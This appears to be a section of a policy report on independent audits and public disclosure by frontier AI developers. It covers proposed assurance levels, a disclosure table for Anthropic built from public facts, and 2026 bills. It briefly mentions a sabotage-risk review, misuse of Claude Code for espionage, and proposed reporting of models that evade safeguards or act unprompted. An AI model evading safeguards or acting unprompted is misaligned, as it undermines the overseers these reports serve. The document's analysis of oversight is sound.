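Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that independent experts with access to confidential information should check developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants check financial statements. They defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. The first three columns below come from their proposal, and the cost figures are their loose estimates. The last column applies the levels to a report on customers.

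| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor relies on | What it could show about a customer report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Mostly the company's own statements, plus tests of one system | The answers match the documents the company handed over |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | A sample of contracts and exceptions matches the report |
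| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The right to examine any system or decision | No major customer or special model is missing, barring very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Surprise inspections, hardware checks, several independent teams | The answers hold even if the company is trying to cheat |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 needed research and might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 for the most advanced. They counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits.

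Much of the customer report should be easier to audit than a safety claim. Accountants already compare totals with invoices and read samples of contracts, so an ordinary audit firm could check revenue, exceptions and refusals. Judging whether a special model refuses less, or whether a monitoring system works, takes an AI evaluator, so two teams could split the job.

Brundage and colleagues also give a strong argument for looking beyond the main model. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Their examples include models fine-tuned for one customer and copies transferred to a data centre that the customer controls. An auditor who examined only the public Claude would miss Claude Gov.

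But their proposal would not cover everything in the template. It concentrates on misuse by malicious people, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If a lawful air strike killed the wrong people, that might count as unintended behaviour if an officer had trusted a bad target list from the model, but not if the officer had misread a correct one. An auditor would need explicit instructions to check red lines and contract exceptions.

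Companies can refuse access. Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose that when a company withholds something without adequate justification, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditing standards already allow. A developer that refused to show its list of exceptions would then be worse off than one that showed a long list.

Box-ticking by auditors is a harder problem. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, failed to stop the fraud, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want a public body to supervise auditors, limits on staff moving between auditors and developers, and, at level 3, auditors paid by someone other than the company they audit. Several of them work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR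 and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have both expertise and an interest in the market.

These safeguards would help, and so would letting auditors choose their own samples. But the objection partly stands, because a long document can satisfy every rule and still leave out what readers need. According to Nolan, about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks to the business, and outsiders still don't know what share of its revenue comes from armies. Specific questions are the best defence, because a developer can easily fill a paragraph about "responsible government partnerships" without saying anything, but would find it much harder to do that when asked "how many customers have an exception to the ban on surveillance?"

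The cost to small developers is easier to deal with. A level 1 audit at $450,000 would take 4.5% of a year's revenue from a company earning $10 million, and about 0.001% of what Anthropic earned in nine months. A small company would pay less to fill in the template because it has fewer customers to sort, and it could publish without an audit until it grew. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to suit the purpose of a rule. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training are common in AI law, but they would work badly here because a small developer with a modest model might sell mostly to police forces. Any developer with defence, intelligence or police customers above a set value should fill in those fields, whatever its size.

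### Anthropic's report, filled in from public facts

Anthropic is the easiest company to try this on because it sued the government and filed a prospectus in the same year. The table uses only information that was public by early December 2026.

| Field | Known | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue by sector | About $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026; no customer above 10% | Every sector's share |
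| Large contracts | Pentagon contract of July 2025 with a $200 million ceiling; use by the National Security Agency, according to press reports | Money received; purpose of most government work; large business contracts |
| Rules and exceptions | General policy for the public and schools; the military's looser policy as of January 2026, from court records | Exceptions in force now, and for which agencies |
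| Special models | Claude Gov, which refuses less | How much less, and on which topics |
| Monitoring | No view of the Pentagon's prompts and no way to change a delivered model | The same facts for other government customers |
| Refusals | "Any lawful use" terms in February 2026; sales to companies based in China | Other refused requests; contracts ended, by reason |
| Incidents | Espionage campaign using Claude Code; four break-ins during security tests; possible link to the Minab strike, unresolved | Rates for each product; incidents on classified networks |
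| Changed commitments | Training pledge dropped in February 2026, with a reason | A complete dated list |

None of the eight rows is complete. The monitoring row comes closest, because of the lawsuit, and the revenue row is furthest away. Anthropic's prospectus sorts customers by how much they spend, so a lack of records can't explain the blank in the revenue row. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that customers outside the five largest provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic could probably also sort most of its direct customers by sector, but it would have more trouble with sales through resellers.

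Anthropic would need the government's permission to fill at least three of the blanks: the purpose of classified work, incidents on classified networks and perhaps some current exceptions. It could fill most of the others itself, including the refusals row. It has worked out how much revenue came from customers who broke its rules, so it presumably recorded why it closed their accounts.

This table also shows why a sensible company might decline to be the first to publish one. A journalist reading it would find a possible link to a bombed school, a dropped pledge and a model that refuses less. A table for a company that has never sued anyone would be mostly empty and would look cleaner.

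Raters and buyers could offset this by counting blanks against a company, as they could with missing limits on military use. But experience suggests that companies don't keep up voluntary reporting. In 2024, developers were asked to submit standard reports for Wan and colleagues' transparency index. Each company that had also been scored the year before published new information, on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. A year later, Meta's score had fallen by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Tougher questions explain some of that, but AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, had also stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used for training. A standard form can get companies to answer quickly, but they stop when they lose interest. The objection that disclosure punishes candid companies therefore holds as long as disclosure is voluntary.

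### What lawmakers, investors and campaigners have proposed

No legislature seems to have considered a public report on a developer's customers, contracts and exceptions. The 2026 proposals mostly concern models, research or finance.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a March bill, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set rules on what developers publish about training data and algorithms. Its lead sponsor, Don Beyer, said the public can have "some insight into how they're being trained" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). In September, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a separate transparency bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

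Campaigners have focused on safety. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for audits of AI models that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

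Two proposals have called for company-wide disclosure. The AUDIT AI Act, which four senators introduced on 19 November, would make public companies disclose their AI spending, the joint ventures and debt behind it, and the risks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* that the Securities and Exchange Commission would have 180 days to write the rules. Investors would learn how a developer pays for its computers, but not which armies it supplies. A proposal that Microsoft's shareholders voted on in December 2025 dealt more directly with customers. It asked for a report on how well the company's human rights checks detect customers who misuse its AI and cloud services, but it did not pass.

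The bill closest to the template is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, sponsored by senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Vincent reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took worrying actions unprompted. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete, report thefts of model weights within 72 hours, and report serious weaknesses in a model within seven days. Companies would therefore report far more often than once a year, and much of what they reported would correspond to the confidential version of the incident field.

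However, the reports would go to the Pentagon, which knows its own contract terms and has pushed developers to drop their limits. It doesn't need a field on exceptions and has little reason to want the public to have one. The senators could make the bill more useful to outsiders by requiring that the same reports go to the congressional committees that oversee the military, and that each company publish a page on its usage rules, special models and monitoring. The $100 million threshold is also too high. It is half the ceiling of the 2025 contracts, so it would include the largest developers but could miss a smaller one whose main customer is the army.
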